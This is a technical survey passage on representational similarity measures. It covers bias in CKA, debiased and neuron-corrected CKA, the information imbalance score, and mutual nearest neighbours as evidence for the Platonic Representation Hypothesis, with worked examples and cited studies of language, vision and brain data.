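Ordinary CKA has another fault, which appears even without outliers. Let X and Y be n × d matrices of independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution. X and Y are unrelated, so a good score should be close to 0. We can calculate the expected score from the linear kernels K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, leaving out the centring at first.

1. A diagonal entry of K is an item's inner product with itself, a sum of d squares, and its average is d. An off-diagonal entry is a sum of d products of unrelated numbers. Its average is 0 and its average square is d.
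2. The numerator of CKA is the sum of K_ij × L_ij. Since X and Y are independent, the average of each product is the product of the averages. The off-diagonal entries contribute 0 and the n diagonal entries contribute d² each, which makes nd².
3. The denominator needs the sum of K_ij². The n(n − 1) off-diagonal entries contribute d each, and the n diagonal entries contribute d² + 2d each. The total is nd(n + d + 1), and L gives the same.
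4. Dividing nd² by nd(n + d + 1) gives d / (n + d + 1).

Centring removes one degree of freedom from the items, so n − 1 replaces n and the result becomes d / (n + d). This is a ratio of averages, which differs negligibly from the average of the ratio when n and d are large.

| Width d | Chance level of linear CKA |
|---|---|
| n/10 | 0.09 |
| n | 0.50 |
| 2n | 0.67 |
| 4n | 0.80 |

*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the chance level of CKA when the widths differ. For large matrices, it is 1 / √((1 + n/d₁)(1 + n/d₂)), where n is the number of inputs and d₁ and d₂ are the widths. For random data with 2,048 texts and the widths of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the chance level is 0.65.

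The size of the bias depends on the data as well as the width, because real representations do not vary equally in all directions. For normal data with unequal variances, the same calculation gives a chance level of about γ / (n + γ), where the participation ratio γ replaces d. With 1,024 items, a layer with 4,096 coordinates but an effective dimension γ of 50 would have a chance level of only 0.05.

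CKA scores are hard to compare across models because unrelated representations score higher when layers are wider. With 1,024 items, unrelated random representations score 0.43 at a width of 768 and 0.80 at a width of 4,096. Larger models usually have wider layers, so their CKA can rise without any increase in agreement. Shi and colleagues report that permutation calibration, the correction proposed by Gröger and colleagues, largely removes CKA's growth with model size.

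### Random data against brain recordings

The bias is especially serious in neuroscience, where brain scans have many measuring points and experiments use few images. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) compared a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with other random matrices of 10 to 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose steeply with the number of columns. By the formula above, it should rise from 0.07 to 0.71 over this range.

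They then compared two image classifiers with brain activity recorded while people looked at the same images. The functional MRI data covered 720 images, and the magnetoencephalography (MEG) data, which record magnetic fields outside the head, covered 1,854. When they replaced the brain data with random numbers, ordinary CKA was still high. Shuffling the real recordings, so that each image was paired with the response to another, barely lowered the score for MRI and did not lower it for MEG.

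The number of measuring points also differed between brain regions, averaging 997 per person in the primary visual cortex but only 112 in a face-selective region in the left hemisphere. With independent random data, 720 images and a very wide network layer, the formula gives 0.76 for the first region and 0.37 for the second. Someone comparing the scores could easily conclude that the network resembles the primary visual cortex more.

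### Debiased CKA

In the derivation, the whole numerator comes from the diagonals, where each item is compared with itself. These entries are large in any representation and contain no information about relationships between different items. Song and colleagues had already solved this problem for HSIC in 2007, while using it to select features for prediction. Their estimator sets the diagonals of K and L to zero before centring, then adjusts the centring so that no term uses the same item twice.

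Let r_i be the sum of row i after the diagonal has been set to zero, and let T be the sum of the whole table. For i ≠ j, the new entry is

K_ij − r_i/(n − 2) − r_j/(n − 2) + T/((n − 1)(n − 2)),

and the diagonal stays at zero. The remaining steps are the same as before: multiply the two tables entry by entry, add up the products and normalise. Song and colleagues proved that the resulting estimate of HSIC, which divides the sum by n(n − 3), equals the true value on average. If X and Y are independent, the expected numerator is therefore 0. The debiased score can also be negative, and its range is −1 to 1.

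In the tests by Murphy and colleagues, debiased CKA was close to 0 for random and shuffled data, and small but positive for correctly paired MRI data. The MRI results also reproduced the earlier finding that early visual regions match early network layers best and later regions match later layers. For MEG data, debiased CKA showed no similarity, possibly because of noise in the recordings.

Debiasing changes the results for the six items considerably. With the narrow Gaussian kernel, CKA falls from 0.96 to 0.79. Much of the agreement therefore remains without the diagonal, and most of it comes from the group R, S and T. The linear results below include those for the outlier V and another outlier, W, which is at 110 in both A and B.

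| Items | Linear CKA | Debiased linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| P to U | 0.07 | −0.32 |
| P to U and V | 0.87 | −0.25 |
| P to U, V and W | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The negative value in the first row fits the earlier finding that the fold scores below chance, since debiased CKA averages exactly 0 over all possible pairings of the items. In the other rows, V alone raises ordinary CKA mainly through its similarity to itself, which debiasing removes. When V and W are both present, debiasing leaves in their similarity to each other, because it is off the diagonal. This is why Nguyen and colleagues could find block structure caused by groups of dominant images even with the debiased estimator.

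Debiasing corrects the average score but not the variation from one sample of items to another. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) examined how many ImageNet images CKA needs for stable results. Most versions of CKA were stable with 10,000 images, ten from each class, but the Gaussian kernel with σ = 0.2 needed 30,000. A kernel that depends on close pairs is more sensitive to which items are sampled.

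### Sampling neurons as well as inputs

Debiased CKA treats the items as a sample from a larger set but takes the coordinates as complete. That is wrong for brain recordings, which cover a tiny fraction of the neurons in a region. Chun and colleagues showed that the debiased score is then too low on average. If the recordings cover Q₁ and Q₂ neurons from regions with effective dimensions γ₁ and γ₂, the expected score is roughly the true CKA multiplied by

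1 / √((1 + (γ₁ − 1)/Q₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/Q₂)).

The score is too low because its denominator is too large. The numerator compares two different sets of neurons, but HSIC(K, K) in the denominator compares one set with itself, so any peculiarity of the recorded neurons counts as agreement. If two regions have identical geometry and an effective dimension of 300, recording 200 neurons from each gives an expected score of about 0.40 instead of 1.

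Murphy and colleagues concluded that debiasing also removes the dependence on the number of features. Chun and colleagues point out that this holds only if the true similarity is zero, as it was for the random matrices. Their own estimator leaves out the terms that pair a neuron with itself. Its numerator and denominator are unbiased, but their ratio is still slightly biased.

They tested the new estimator on recordings from two monkeys, each with about 1,000 electrodes. When they split the electrodes in one brain region into two sets, the true similarity was 1 on average. The new estimator came close to that even with few electrodes, while ordinary and debiased CKA were far too low. Between the two animals, the corrected similarity was about 0.6 in the primary visual cortex, 0.45 in an intermediate area (V4) and 0.3 in the inferior temporal cortex, which responds to whole objects. Image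 classifiers also matched the inferior temporal cortex less well than the primary visual cortex, but relative to the similarity between the two animals, they matched all three areas about equally well.

Artificial networks need this correction only when the recorded neurons are treated as a sample from a larger set. Researchers can usually record every coordinate of a layer, so they can compare two particular layers without sampling neurons. If they keep only some of the coordinates, or treat a layer as a sample from a much wider one, the debiased score will be too low, especially for narrow layers.

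### Noise in a language-model comparison

The small-sample bias can also distort comparisons between ways of extracting a representation from the same model. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) tested whether averaging the vectors of 128 generated tokens works better than using the vector of a single token. They gave the language model Qwen3-14B the captions of 1,024 images from Wikipedia, asked it to imagine each scene, and compared its vectors with those that the image encoder DINOv2 produced for the images.

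Averaging reduces noise, so they needed to know how noise alone affects the score. They added random noise, equally strong in all directions, to the averaged vectors and repeated this 100 times. Ordinary CKA rose, even when they had shuffled the images and captions so that there was no real correspondence. This is probably because noise in every direction raises the effective dimension γ, and the chance level, γ / (n + γ), rises with it.

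Debiased CKA behaved as a similarity score should, in that the noise lowered it when the pairs were correct and did not change it on average when they were shuffled. The averaged vectors scored 0.41, compared with 0.29 for the best single token and 0.18 for the average over the prompt's tokens. Ordinary CKA could have partly hidden the advantage of averaging, because it would have scored noisier vectors higher.

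Averaging across tokens also gave a larger share of common neighbours among the ten nearest, at 0.15 against 0.09 for the best single token. Wang and colleagues used debiased CKA as their main score because neighbour counts varied more on their smaller datasets and depended on the choice of k.

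## Information imbalance, an asymmetric score from neighbour ranks, 2021–2025

Neighbour overlap and CKA give the same value whichever of two representations, A or B, comes first. Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking the information content of distance measures*, wanted a score that could differ between the two directions. They asked whether items close in A are also close in B, and whether the reverse holds. If only the first is true, they call A the more informative of the two. Correlation and mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, cannot show this difference because both are symmetric, as Sharma, Liu and Ozawa (2024) point out in *Selecting Relevant Structural Features for Glassy Dynamics by Information Imbalance*.

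The score was meant for databases with many measurements per item but few items, such as medical records. If distances calculated from a handful of measurements predict each item's nearest neighbours based on all of them, the other measurements add little. Glielmo and colleagues mentioned the layers of neural networks only as a possible later use.

### From ranks to a score

The calculation has three steps.

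1. For each item, find its nearest neighbour in A.
2. Look up that neighbour's rank from the same item in B.
3. Average these ranks over all n items and multiply by 2/n.

The result is the information imbalance from A to B, written Δ(A → B). It uses the ranks counted in the first row of the co-ranking matrix. For the six items, the nearest neighbours in A have ranks 2, 3, 1, 1, 2 and 3 in B. Their mean is 2, so Δ(A → B) = 2/6 × 2 = 0.67. In the other direction, the ranks are 5, 5, 1, 1, 2 and 5, with a mean of 3.17, so Δ(B → A) = 1.06. Lower values mean better prediction, so A predicts B better than B predicts A, as expected when B is a folded copy of A.

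The factor 2/n makes the expected score 1 for unrelated representations. If B is unrelated to A, an item's nearest neighbour in A is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n − 1 in B. The average rank is n/2, and 2/n × n/2 = 1. The best score is 2/n, when every nearest neighbour in A is also the nearest in B. That is 0.33 for six items and 0.002 for a thousand. The worst is 2(n − 1)/n, which is just under 2 for large n, so a score can exceed 1, as Δ(B → A) does here.

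Definitions vary slightly. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, multiply the mean rank by 2/(n − 1). Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, count ranks from 0 and divide by n − 2 instead of n − 1, which makes the best score exactly 0. The difference is negligible with thousands of items, but for the six items the second variant gives 0.50 and 1.08.

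That variant is also a rescaling of two older scores, trustworthiness and continuity. If A is the data and B the map, trustworthiness at k = 1 equals 1 − Δ(B → A)/2 and continuity equals 1 − Δ(A → B)/2. The six items had a trustworthiness of 0.46 and a continuity of 0.75, which convert to Δ(B → A) = 1.08 and Δ(A → B) = 0.50. Glielmo and colleagues added a definition for whole populations and a way of interpreting the two directions together.

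### The same score for a whole population

A rank only makes sense within a sample, so the population definition replaces it with a share. Take an item and a distance from it in A, and let c_A be the share of the population that lies within that distance. Define c_B in the same way for B. Statisticians call such quantities copula variables, and in a sample c_A is roughly the rank divided by n. The definition is

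Δ(A → B) = 2 × the average of c_B when c_A = ε, as ε shrinks to 0.

The score takes two items that are almost as close as possible in A and measures what share of the population is closer to the first item in B than the second item is. If A and B are equivalent, that share shrinks to 0 along with ε. If they are independent, it averages one half, which is doubled to give a score of 1.

A larger version of the fold shows how far six items are from this limit. Suppose a huge number of items are spread evenly along A from −1 to 1, and B again takes absolute values. Items that are close in A are always close in B, so Δ(A → B) is 0. In the other direction, an item's nearest neighbour in B is equally likely to be on either side of zero. If it is on the same side as the item, it is also very close in A. If it is on the opposite side, it is near the item's mirror image, and on average two thirds of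 the population is closer to the item in A. The average share across both cases is one third, and Δ(B → A) is twice that, or 0.67. It stays below 1 because B still preserves each item's distance from zero.

### Four relationships on a plane

Glielmo and colleagues plot the imbalance in one direction against the imbalance in the other, with one point for each pair of representations, on what they call the information imbalance plane. They illustrate it with points from a three-dimensional normal distribution that is a tenth as wide along z as along x and y. Each representation keeps some of the coordinates. The last example uses a separate four-dimensional distribution that is equally wide in all directions.

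| Relationship | Δ(A → B) | Δ(B → A) | A and B in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | near 0 | near 0 | xyz and xy |
| Independent | near 1 | near 1 | x and y |
| A contains B | near 0 | clearly higher | xy and x |
| Partly shared | intermediate | about the same | two sets of three coordinates with two in common |

The score can detect that one representation contains another because two points that are close in the xy plane must also be close along x, but two points that are close along x may be far apart along y. In the DADApy software paper, Glielmo and colleagues describe the score in this case as near 0 from the larger representation to the smaller and near 1 in the other direction. The second value is usually lower than that, because the smaller representation is part of the larger one. For two independent normal coordinates of equal variance, the score from x to xy is about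 0.56 in a large sample.

The example also shows two limits of the word "contains". First, if A contains B, then A varies in ways that B doesn't, but the extra variation may be meaningless. The space xy would still contain x if y came from a random number generator. Second, z is independent of x and y, so xyz has information that xy lacks, but the two score as equivalent because z varies over a small range. Like linear CKA, information imbalance gives little weight to directions of small variance.

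### One neighbour or several

Each item contributes only one rank, which can be anything from 1 to n − 1. For unrelated representations, the score therefore varies around 1 with a standard deviation of roughly 1/√(3n), which is 0.02 for a thousand items and 0.006 for ten thousand. The true standard deviation is somewhat larger, because many items are each other's nearest neighbours and their ranks are not independent. With six items, the standard deviation is about 0.2, so a score of 1.06 cannot be distinguished from 1.

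Averaging the B-ranks of the k nearest neighbours in A can reduce this noise. Wild, Wodaczek and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic feature selection and weighting in molecular systems using Differentiable Information Imbalance*, credit the idea to Del Tatto, Fortunato and colleagues (2023), in *Robust inference of causality in high-dimensional dynamical processes from the Information Imbalance*. Averaging also raises the lowest possible score to (k + 1)/n, because even in identical representations the k nearest neighbours have ranks 1 to k, which average (k + 1)/2. At k = n − 1 the score, like neighbour overlap, is 1 for any pair of representations.

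| k | Δ(A → B) | Δ(B → A) | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.06 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the six items, the difference between the two directions shrinks at k = 2 and reverses at k = 3. With thousands of items, a few extra neighbours should distort the comparison much less.

Wild and colleagues use a smoother version that weights all of item i's neighbours instead of picking one. They give item j the weight exp(−d_ij/λ), where d_ij is its distance from i in A, and scale the weights to add up to 1. As λ shrinks, all the weight moves to the nearest neighbour, which gives the original score. Unlike ranks in A, these weights change gradually when the coordinates of A are rescaled, so one can use gradient descent to search for the scaling that best predicts B.

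They tested this on 1,500 points with ten independent normal coordinates. For the target distances, they multiplied the coordinates by 5, 2, 1, 1, 0.5 and five numbers close to zero. The search recovered 5.0, 2.3, 1.2, 1.2 and 0.6, with almost nothing for the rest, and the score fell to 0.003. When the method could keep only two coordinates, the score was still 0.085. Those two coordinates account for 93% of the variance in the target, so the score can be below 0.1 even when three of the five coordinates that mattered are missing.

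The score is an average over items, so it also favours large groups. Wild, Sozio and colleagues (2024) met this problem in *Maximally informative feature selection using Information Imbalance*, with hospital records of 1,308 patients, of whom 717 had neither a severe event nor a complication. The unweighted score led to poor predictions for the smaller groups, so they weighted the groups. A collection of photographs or texts with one dominant subject could cause the same problem when comparing networks.

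### Larger samples and near misses

Acevedo and colleagues argue that neighbour overlap is too strict. If an item's tenth neighbour in A is its eleventh in B, overlap at k = 10 counts it as lost, although it has barely moved. Information imbalance instead reflects how far down B's ranking each item's nearest neighbour in A falls. If every item's nearest neighbour in A has rank 11 in B, the score is 0.022 for a thousand items and 0.000022 for a million.

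This difference matters more as n grows. Suppose B is a noisy copy of A. With more items, the nearest neighbour in A gets closer, but the noise moves it by the same distance in B, past more of the other items. Overlap at a fixed k therefore falls towards 0. The neighbour's rank in B grows in proportion to n, so the score, which divides by n, settles at a value that depends on the noise.

The score needs more items to settle when the data fill more dimensions. In a small sample, even the nearest neighbour in A is fairly far away, which makes A look like a worse predictor than it is. The typical distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks as n^(−1/d) when n items fill d dimensions. Halving that distance takes twice as many items on a line and about a thousand times as many in ten dimensions. Scores from samples of different sizes are therefore not strictly comparable, even though their chance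 level is always 1.

Because information imbalance tolerates near misses, it can also make agreement look closer than it is. Suppose that B sorts a thousand items into ten well-separated clusters of equal size, and that each item's neighbours in A always belong to the right cluster but are otherwise random. The nearest neighbour's rank in B then ranges from 1 to about 100 and averages about 50, so the information imbalance is 0.10. With m clusters it is about 1/m. Overlap at k = 10 would also be about 0.10, because the ten neighbours in A are a random draw from a cluster of 100. The two representations agree only on the clusters, but 0.10 would pass as close agreement on information imbalance and weak agreement on overlap.

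### What "information" means here

The score concerns how well closeness in one representation predicts closeness in another. It is linked to information theory by an inequality from Del Tatto and colleagues, which Umar and colleagues examine in simple cases. Let D measure how much the distribution of distances in B changes when one considers only pairs of items that practically coincide in A. (D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes.) Then, approximately,

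Δ(A → B) ≥ 2 × exp(−D − 1).

A low score therefore guarantees a large D, but a high score puts little constraint on D. If A and B are independent, D is 0 and the right-hand side is 0.74, while the score is 1.

Umar and colleagues found that D = −½ ln(1 − ρ²) − ½ρ² for two normal variables with correlation ρ. The score also has an exact large-sample value in this case, which makes a given score easier to interpret.

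1. With many items, an item i and its nearest neighbour j have practically the same value in A, so they differ in B only through the part of B that A doesn't determine.
2. Half the score is the chance that a third, random item k is closer to i in B than j is. This happens when the gap from i to j plus the gap from i to k has the same sign as the first gap minus the second.
3. That sum and difference are normal with correlation −ρ²/√(3 − 2ρ²). The standard formula for two normal variables having the same sign then gives Δ = 1 − (2/π) × arcsin(ρ²/√(3 − 2ρ²)).

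| Correlation ρ | Information imbalance | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

A correlation of 0.9, usually considered strong, still gives a score of 0.52. The bound is tight only when the variables are closely related, as Umar and colleagues also found. The formula is the same in both directions, so noise alone need not produce an asymmetry. For example, a noisy copy of a single normal variable does not score as less informative than the original.

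The score also doesn't follow the rules of information in the strict sense. Stretching one coordinate is reversible and so loses no information, but it changes the nearest neighbours and therefore the score. Acevedo and colleagues compared the neighbourhoods of averaged token vectors in two language models and found that late layers predict early layers better than early layers predict late ones. A later layer taken as a whole can't hold more information about the input than an earlier one, because a network computes each layer from the one before, but this limit doesn't apply to how well the neighbourhoods of averaged vectors predict each other.

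Glielmo and colleagues compared ten indicators of national Covid-19 policy with the state of the epidemic two weeks later, measured by weekly deaths and the share of positive tests. The score from policy to epidemic fell to about 0.28 when they used nearly all the indicators, while the reverse score stayed high. They took this as a sign that the policies worked. But ten indicators can easily carry more information than two, so the asymmetry alone is weak evidence of cause and effect.

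### Image classifiers trained on wrong labels

Umar and colleagues used the score to study how wrong labels affect a network. They trained small networks on handwritten digits and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, replacing some of the training labels at random. For each width, they trained ten copies from different random starts and compared all 90 ordered pairs on 2,000 test images.

When the training set contained wrong labels, the test error and the information imbalance between hidden layers both fell, rose and fell again as the networks became wider. In the widest networks, the imbalance approached 0 at every level of label noise, although the test error did not. In the layer just before the output, however, the copies still differed, and they differed more when more labels were wrong. The damage from wrong labels was therefore mostly at the end of the network.

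One control limits what a score near 0 can show. In very wide networks, hidden layers trained on correct labels and hidden layers with random, untrained weights also predicted each other's neighbourhoods. The agreement probably comes from the images themselves, as with CKA's high scores for untrained early layers. Mutual prediction between two trained networks is therefore evidence that they learned the same thing only if untrained networks of the same width do worse.

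### A shared phase in language models

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, compared the language models OPT, Llama-3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral. Each has roughly seven or eight billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096. They drew 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three text collections, divided each collection's sequences into five sets of 10,000, and represented each sequence by the vector of its last token.

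They first estimated each layer's intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe the data locally. It was roughly in the tens, far below the layer's width. In most models it peaked between layers 7 and 20, and in OPT between layers 17 and 23. They then used information imbalance to measure how the layers at the peak relate to other layers.

The score from a layer to the first layer was high around the peak, so sequences close together at the peak were not close at the input. The first layer's vector for the last token depends mainly on that token, so neighbours there are sequences that end in the same or a similar word. For each layer, Cheng and colleagues also counted how many of the following layers it predicted with a score of at most 0.1. This number dipped at the peak, so the layers there also differ from later ones.

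Across models, low scores clustered where the peaks of both models met, although some occurred elsewhere. The scores were asymmetric. Pythia and OPT, which had the highest intrinsic dimensions, predicted the other models' representations better than those models predicted theirs, but Pythia and OPT predicted each other about equally well.

This is the pattern of xy and x, in which the representation with more dimensions contains the other. Extra dimensions of pure noise could produce it, but two other results suggest that noise is not the whole explanation. The peak disappeared when the researchers shuffled the words of the texts, and classifiers trained on the peak layers were good at detecting errors of syntax and meaning. The extra dimensions therefore seem to depend on language structure, but the results do not show that the dimensions Pythia has and Llama lacks are useful.

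Cheng and colleagues also tried three symmetric scores: neighbour overlap, linear CKA and representational similarity analysis, which correlates the two sets of pairwise similarities. Only CKA gave results they could interpret, and it broadly confirmed which layers match across models. Both CKA and information imbalance therefore support the location of the shared phase, but only information imbalance supports the claims about containment.

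### Translations

Acevedo and colleagues looked for layers that represent meaning by comparing inputs that mean the same but look different. They took 1,000 to 3,000 sentence pairs from translated novels, each pairing English with one of six other European languages. They gave both sentences to DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, and compared their representations at each layer. When they shuffled the pairs, the score was close to 1 at every layer, as expected for unrelated sentences.

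With correctly paired translations, the information imbalance was lowest in the middle layers for all six languages. The first and last layers process the actual words, so it makes sense that translations resemble each other less there. Averaging the vectors of the last 20 tokens gave better scores than joining them end to end, and both were better than using the last token alone. Larger models also did better, with DeepSeek-V3 ahead of Llama-3 models of one, three and eight billion parameters.

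The other scores agreed on the best layers but not on how similar the representations were there. Neighbour overlap peaked at about 0.1 for the last token, 0.2 for joined vectors and 0.4 for averaged ones. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that it underestimates convergence because it doesn't count near misses. That may be part of the reason, but real disagreement about the closest neighbours would also lower overlap, and information imbalance would partly hide that disagreement. For joined vectors, CKA was high in the first layers, where the two rank-based scores showed little similarity. These vectors have 143,360 coordinates for at most 3,000 sentences, so the small-sample bias of ordinary CKA could well explain the difference.

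Representations of English sentences predicted those of their translations better than the reverse, mainly in the last quarter of the network, while the middle layers were nearly symmetric. When DeepSeek-V3 and the eight-billion-parameter Llama-3 were given the same English text, their representations predicted each other about equally well up to the middle of the networks, after which DeepSeek-V3's were much better predictors. Acevedo and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek-V3's representations are more informative. But late layers generally predict earlier ones better than the reverse, so the gap could also arise if the two models reach the same stage of processing at different relative depths.

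In a further test with Qwen3-8B and twelve languages, those with a larger share of the web had lower scores when predicted from English. The correlation was −0.86 without Chinese and −0.56 (p = 0.06) with it. The researchers had a reason to exclude Chinese, because their source's figure for Chinese web content looked unrealistically small, but they decided to do so after finding that it was the only outlier.

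### Images and captions

Acevedo and colleagues first compared images within a single vision model, using 1,000 pairs of different photographs of the same kind of thing, such as two accordions. In DINOv2, the score fell steadily to about 0.35 at the last layer. In image-gpt-large, which learned to predict an image's next pixel as a language model predicts the next word, the score was lowest about 42% of the way through, at 0.65, and rose to 0.85 at the end. The layers that best represent what a picture shows are therefore at the end of DINOv2 but in the middle of image-gpt-large, so comparing only last layers would have made image-gpt-large look worse than it is.

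They then paired photographs from the Flickr30k collection with human captions, joining the five captions of each image into one text. They compared DeepSeek-V3's representations at one fixed layer, about 60% of the way through the network, with those at every layer of each vision model. The table gives the lowest scores.

| Vision model | From language to image | From image to language |
|---|---|---|
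| DINOv2-large | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| image-gpt-large | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The best layers were the same ones found in the earlier test on pairs of photographs. That test involved no text, so this is good evidence that the match comes from the content of the pictures. The two models would also score 0.10 if they agreed only on ten equally common kinds of scene, so the score doesn't show whether they agree on finer details.

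In both rows, the captions predict the images better than the images predict the captions. This may be because the language model's vectors also vary with things that have no counterpart in the image, such as the wording the five captioners chose. That would make neighbours among the captions harder to predict from neighbours among the images. This explanation is more likely than a few sentences holding more information about a scene than a photograph of it.

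For comparison, Acevedo and colleagues measured CLIP, a pair of encoders trained together on images and captions. Its lowest score was about 0.25, and its scores in the two directions were more alike. They conclude that DeepSeek-V3 and DINOv2, which were trained separately, match each other better than CLIP's two encoders do. This is true from language to image, and it also held for captions short enough for CLIP to process in full, where DeepSeek-V3 and DINOv2 scored 0.11 and CLIP scored 0.18. From image to language, however, DeepSeek-V3 and DINOv2 scored 0.30, which is worse than CLIP's 0.25. Averaged over both directions, they scored 0.20 against CLIP's 0.25, a much smaller advantage than from language to image alone.

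The size of the vision model made little difference. The small version of DINOv2 reached 0.15, and the base and large versions both reached 0.10.

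## Mutual nearest neighbours and the 2024 claim that models converge

In 2024, Huh and colleagues used neighbour overlap, which they called mutual k-nearest neighbours (mutual kNN), as evidence for their Platonic Representation Hypothesis. This is the claim that neural networks are converging to a shared statistical model of reality, even when their objectives, training data and modalities differ. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the hypothesis, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and networks trained on either would recover more and more of the world behind them.

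In 2021, Bansal and colleagues had already described part of this idea as the "Anna Karenina scenario", after Tolstoy's line about happy families, in which all networks that perform well represent the world alike. Huh and colleagues add that the shared representation reflects how likely the events behind the data are to happen, and to happen together.

Huh and colleagues define agreement through kernels. In an example on the paper's project page, if a text encoder and an image encoder are aligned, the text encoder represents the words "apple" and "orange" about as similarly as the image encoder represents pictures of the two fruits.

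Some of the earlier evidence cited in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" comes from model stitching, which needs no similarity score. A researcher joins the first layers of one network to the last layers of another through a small trainable layer, then checks whether the combined network still works. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi joined image classifiers trained on different photo collections, and the combined networks still performed well. Merullo and colleagues later connected a vision model to a language model with a single linear layer, and the combination could caption images and answer questions about them. But a trainable layer can stretch some directions and squeeze others, so two networks may stitch together well and still have quite different kernels.

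### From captions to a score

Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using 1,024 images and their captions from WIT, a Wikipedia dataset. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models were all Vision Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, but they differed in size and training. Some had learned to classify images, some to fill in missing patches (MAE), and some to match images with captions (CLIP). Others had learned from images without labels or text (DINOv2).

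The score for one vision model and one language model takes four steps.

1. Run the images through the vision model and the captions through the language model, and keep one vector per item from every layer. For images, this is the vector of the class token, an extra token that summarises the whole image. For captions, it is the average over all tokens.
2. Cut values above the 95th percentile down to that level, because a few coordinates in transformers take extreme values. Also scale each vector to length 1.
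3. For a given pair of layers, find each item's ten nearest neighbours in both representations and average the share they have in common.
4. Repeat this for every pair of layers, and report the highest score.

The details of the first two steps affect the result. When Huh and colleagues used only the caption's last token, they found no strong alignment. Prompting the language model to complete a description of the image made the last token usable, but the scores were slightly lower than with averaging. Cutting extreme values changes individual coordinates, so rotating the vectors can change the final score. The protocol also doesn't subtract each coordinate's mean, although cosine similarity depends on where the origin is. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) found that subtracting the mean and normalising consistently raised the alignment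 between models. Scores from papers that prepare their vectors differently are therefore hard to compare.

In their table of metrics, Huh and colleagues describe mutual kNN as intersection over union, which is the Jaccard coefficient, but their formula divides the number of shared neighbours by k rather than by the size of the union.

### Seventy-eight vision models

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with one another, which requires no captions. They used 1,000 scene photographs from Places-365, again with k = 10. To measure competence, they trained linear classifiers on each model's representations for 19 tasks. A model counted as solving a task if it reached at least 80% of the best model's performance on that task.

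"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" then groups the models by how many tasks they solved and averages the overlap within each group. It summarises the result as "all strong models are alike, each weak model is weak in its own way", because the models that solved more tasks had more neighbours in common.

The choice of models may explain part of this result. Of the 78 models, 17 were Vision Transformers, 49 were ResNet-18s, which are small convolutional networks, and 12 were larger ResNet-50s. Most of the ResNet-18s were trained on different collections of realistic and artificial images. Nine of the ResNet-50s were trained on artificial images, and one was not trained at all. So many of the weaker models probably learned from images that looked nothing like photographs or one another's training images. The strong models may be alike partly because they learned from similar pictures.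 To separate the effect of competence from that of training data, one would have to compare strong and weak models trained on the same data.

### Language models and photographs

When comparing language models with vision models, Huh and colleagues scored each language model on how well it predicts web text. The score was 1 minus the bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions. A better model needs fewer bits, so it scores higher. Alignment with vision models rose roughly linearly with this score. Better vision models also aligned more closely with language models.

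CLIP unsurprisingly had the highest scores, since it was trained on captions. Its scores fell after further training on image classification. The results for DINOv2 are more informative because it learned from images alone.

All the scores were low, however. The highest that Huh and colleagues mention is 0.16, which means that the two models shared an average of 1.6 of each item's ten nearest neighbours. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) used the same protocol and got 0.135 for DINOv2 and a three-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model. The chance level is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. Reporting only the best pair of layers raises the score slightly. If the items' neighbourhoods are independent, chance scores with 1,024 items have a standard deviation of about 0.001, so the best of a thousand unrelated pairs would score about 0.013.

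The agreement is therefore real, but most neighbours differ. Huh and colleagues ask whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a sign of major differences, and leave the question open. One could approach it by measuring how many neighbours two language models share when given the same captions. If that score were also low, 0.16 would look much more impressive.

They also plotted language models' alignment with DINOv2 against their scores on two tests, adding newer models such as Llama 3, Gemma and Mixtral. Scores on HellaSwag, which tests common sense, rose linearly with alignment. Scores on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, stayed low at first and then rose steeply. Both results fit the hypothesis, but larger and better-trained language models improve at many things at once, so the plots don't show that arranging captions the way a vision model arranges images helps with arithmetic.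 Koepke and colleagues later found that alignment levels off in newer models even as their scores on reasoning tests keep rising.

### What ten neighbours leave out

Mutual kNN reduces a representation to an unordered set of k neighbours for each item. In the six-item example with k = 2, T's nearest neighbours are S then R in A, and R then S in B, so T still counts as perfectly preserved. The score also doesn't depend on how far down the ranking a lost neighbour has moved.

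Distances affect the score only by determining which items are on the list, so a few extreme items can't dominate the result the way the outlier V did with linear CKA.

Mutual kNN also ignores everything beyond the k-th neighbour, which is a more serious omission for a claim about models of reality. Suppose two networks sort photographs into tight groups of dogs, wolves and trucks, and each photograph has the same ten nearest neighbours in both networks, all from its own group. One network places the dogs beside the wolves, and the other places them beside the trucks. Mutual kNN with k = 10 is 1, although the networks differ on whether dogs are closer to wolves or to trucks, which a model of the world ought to include.

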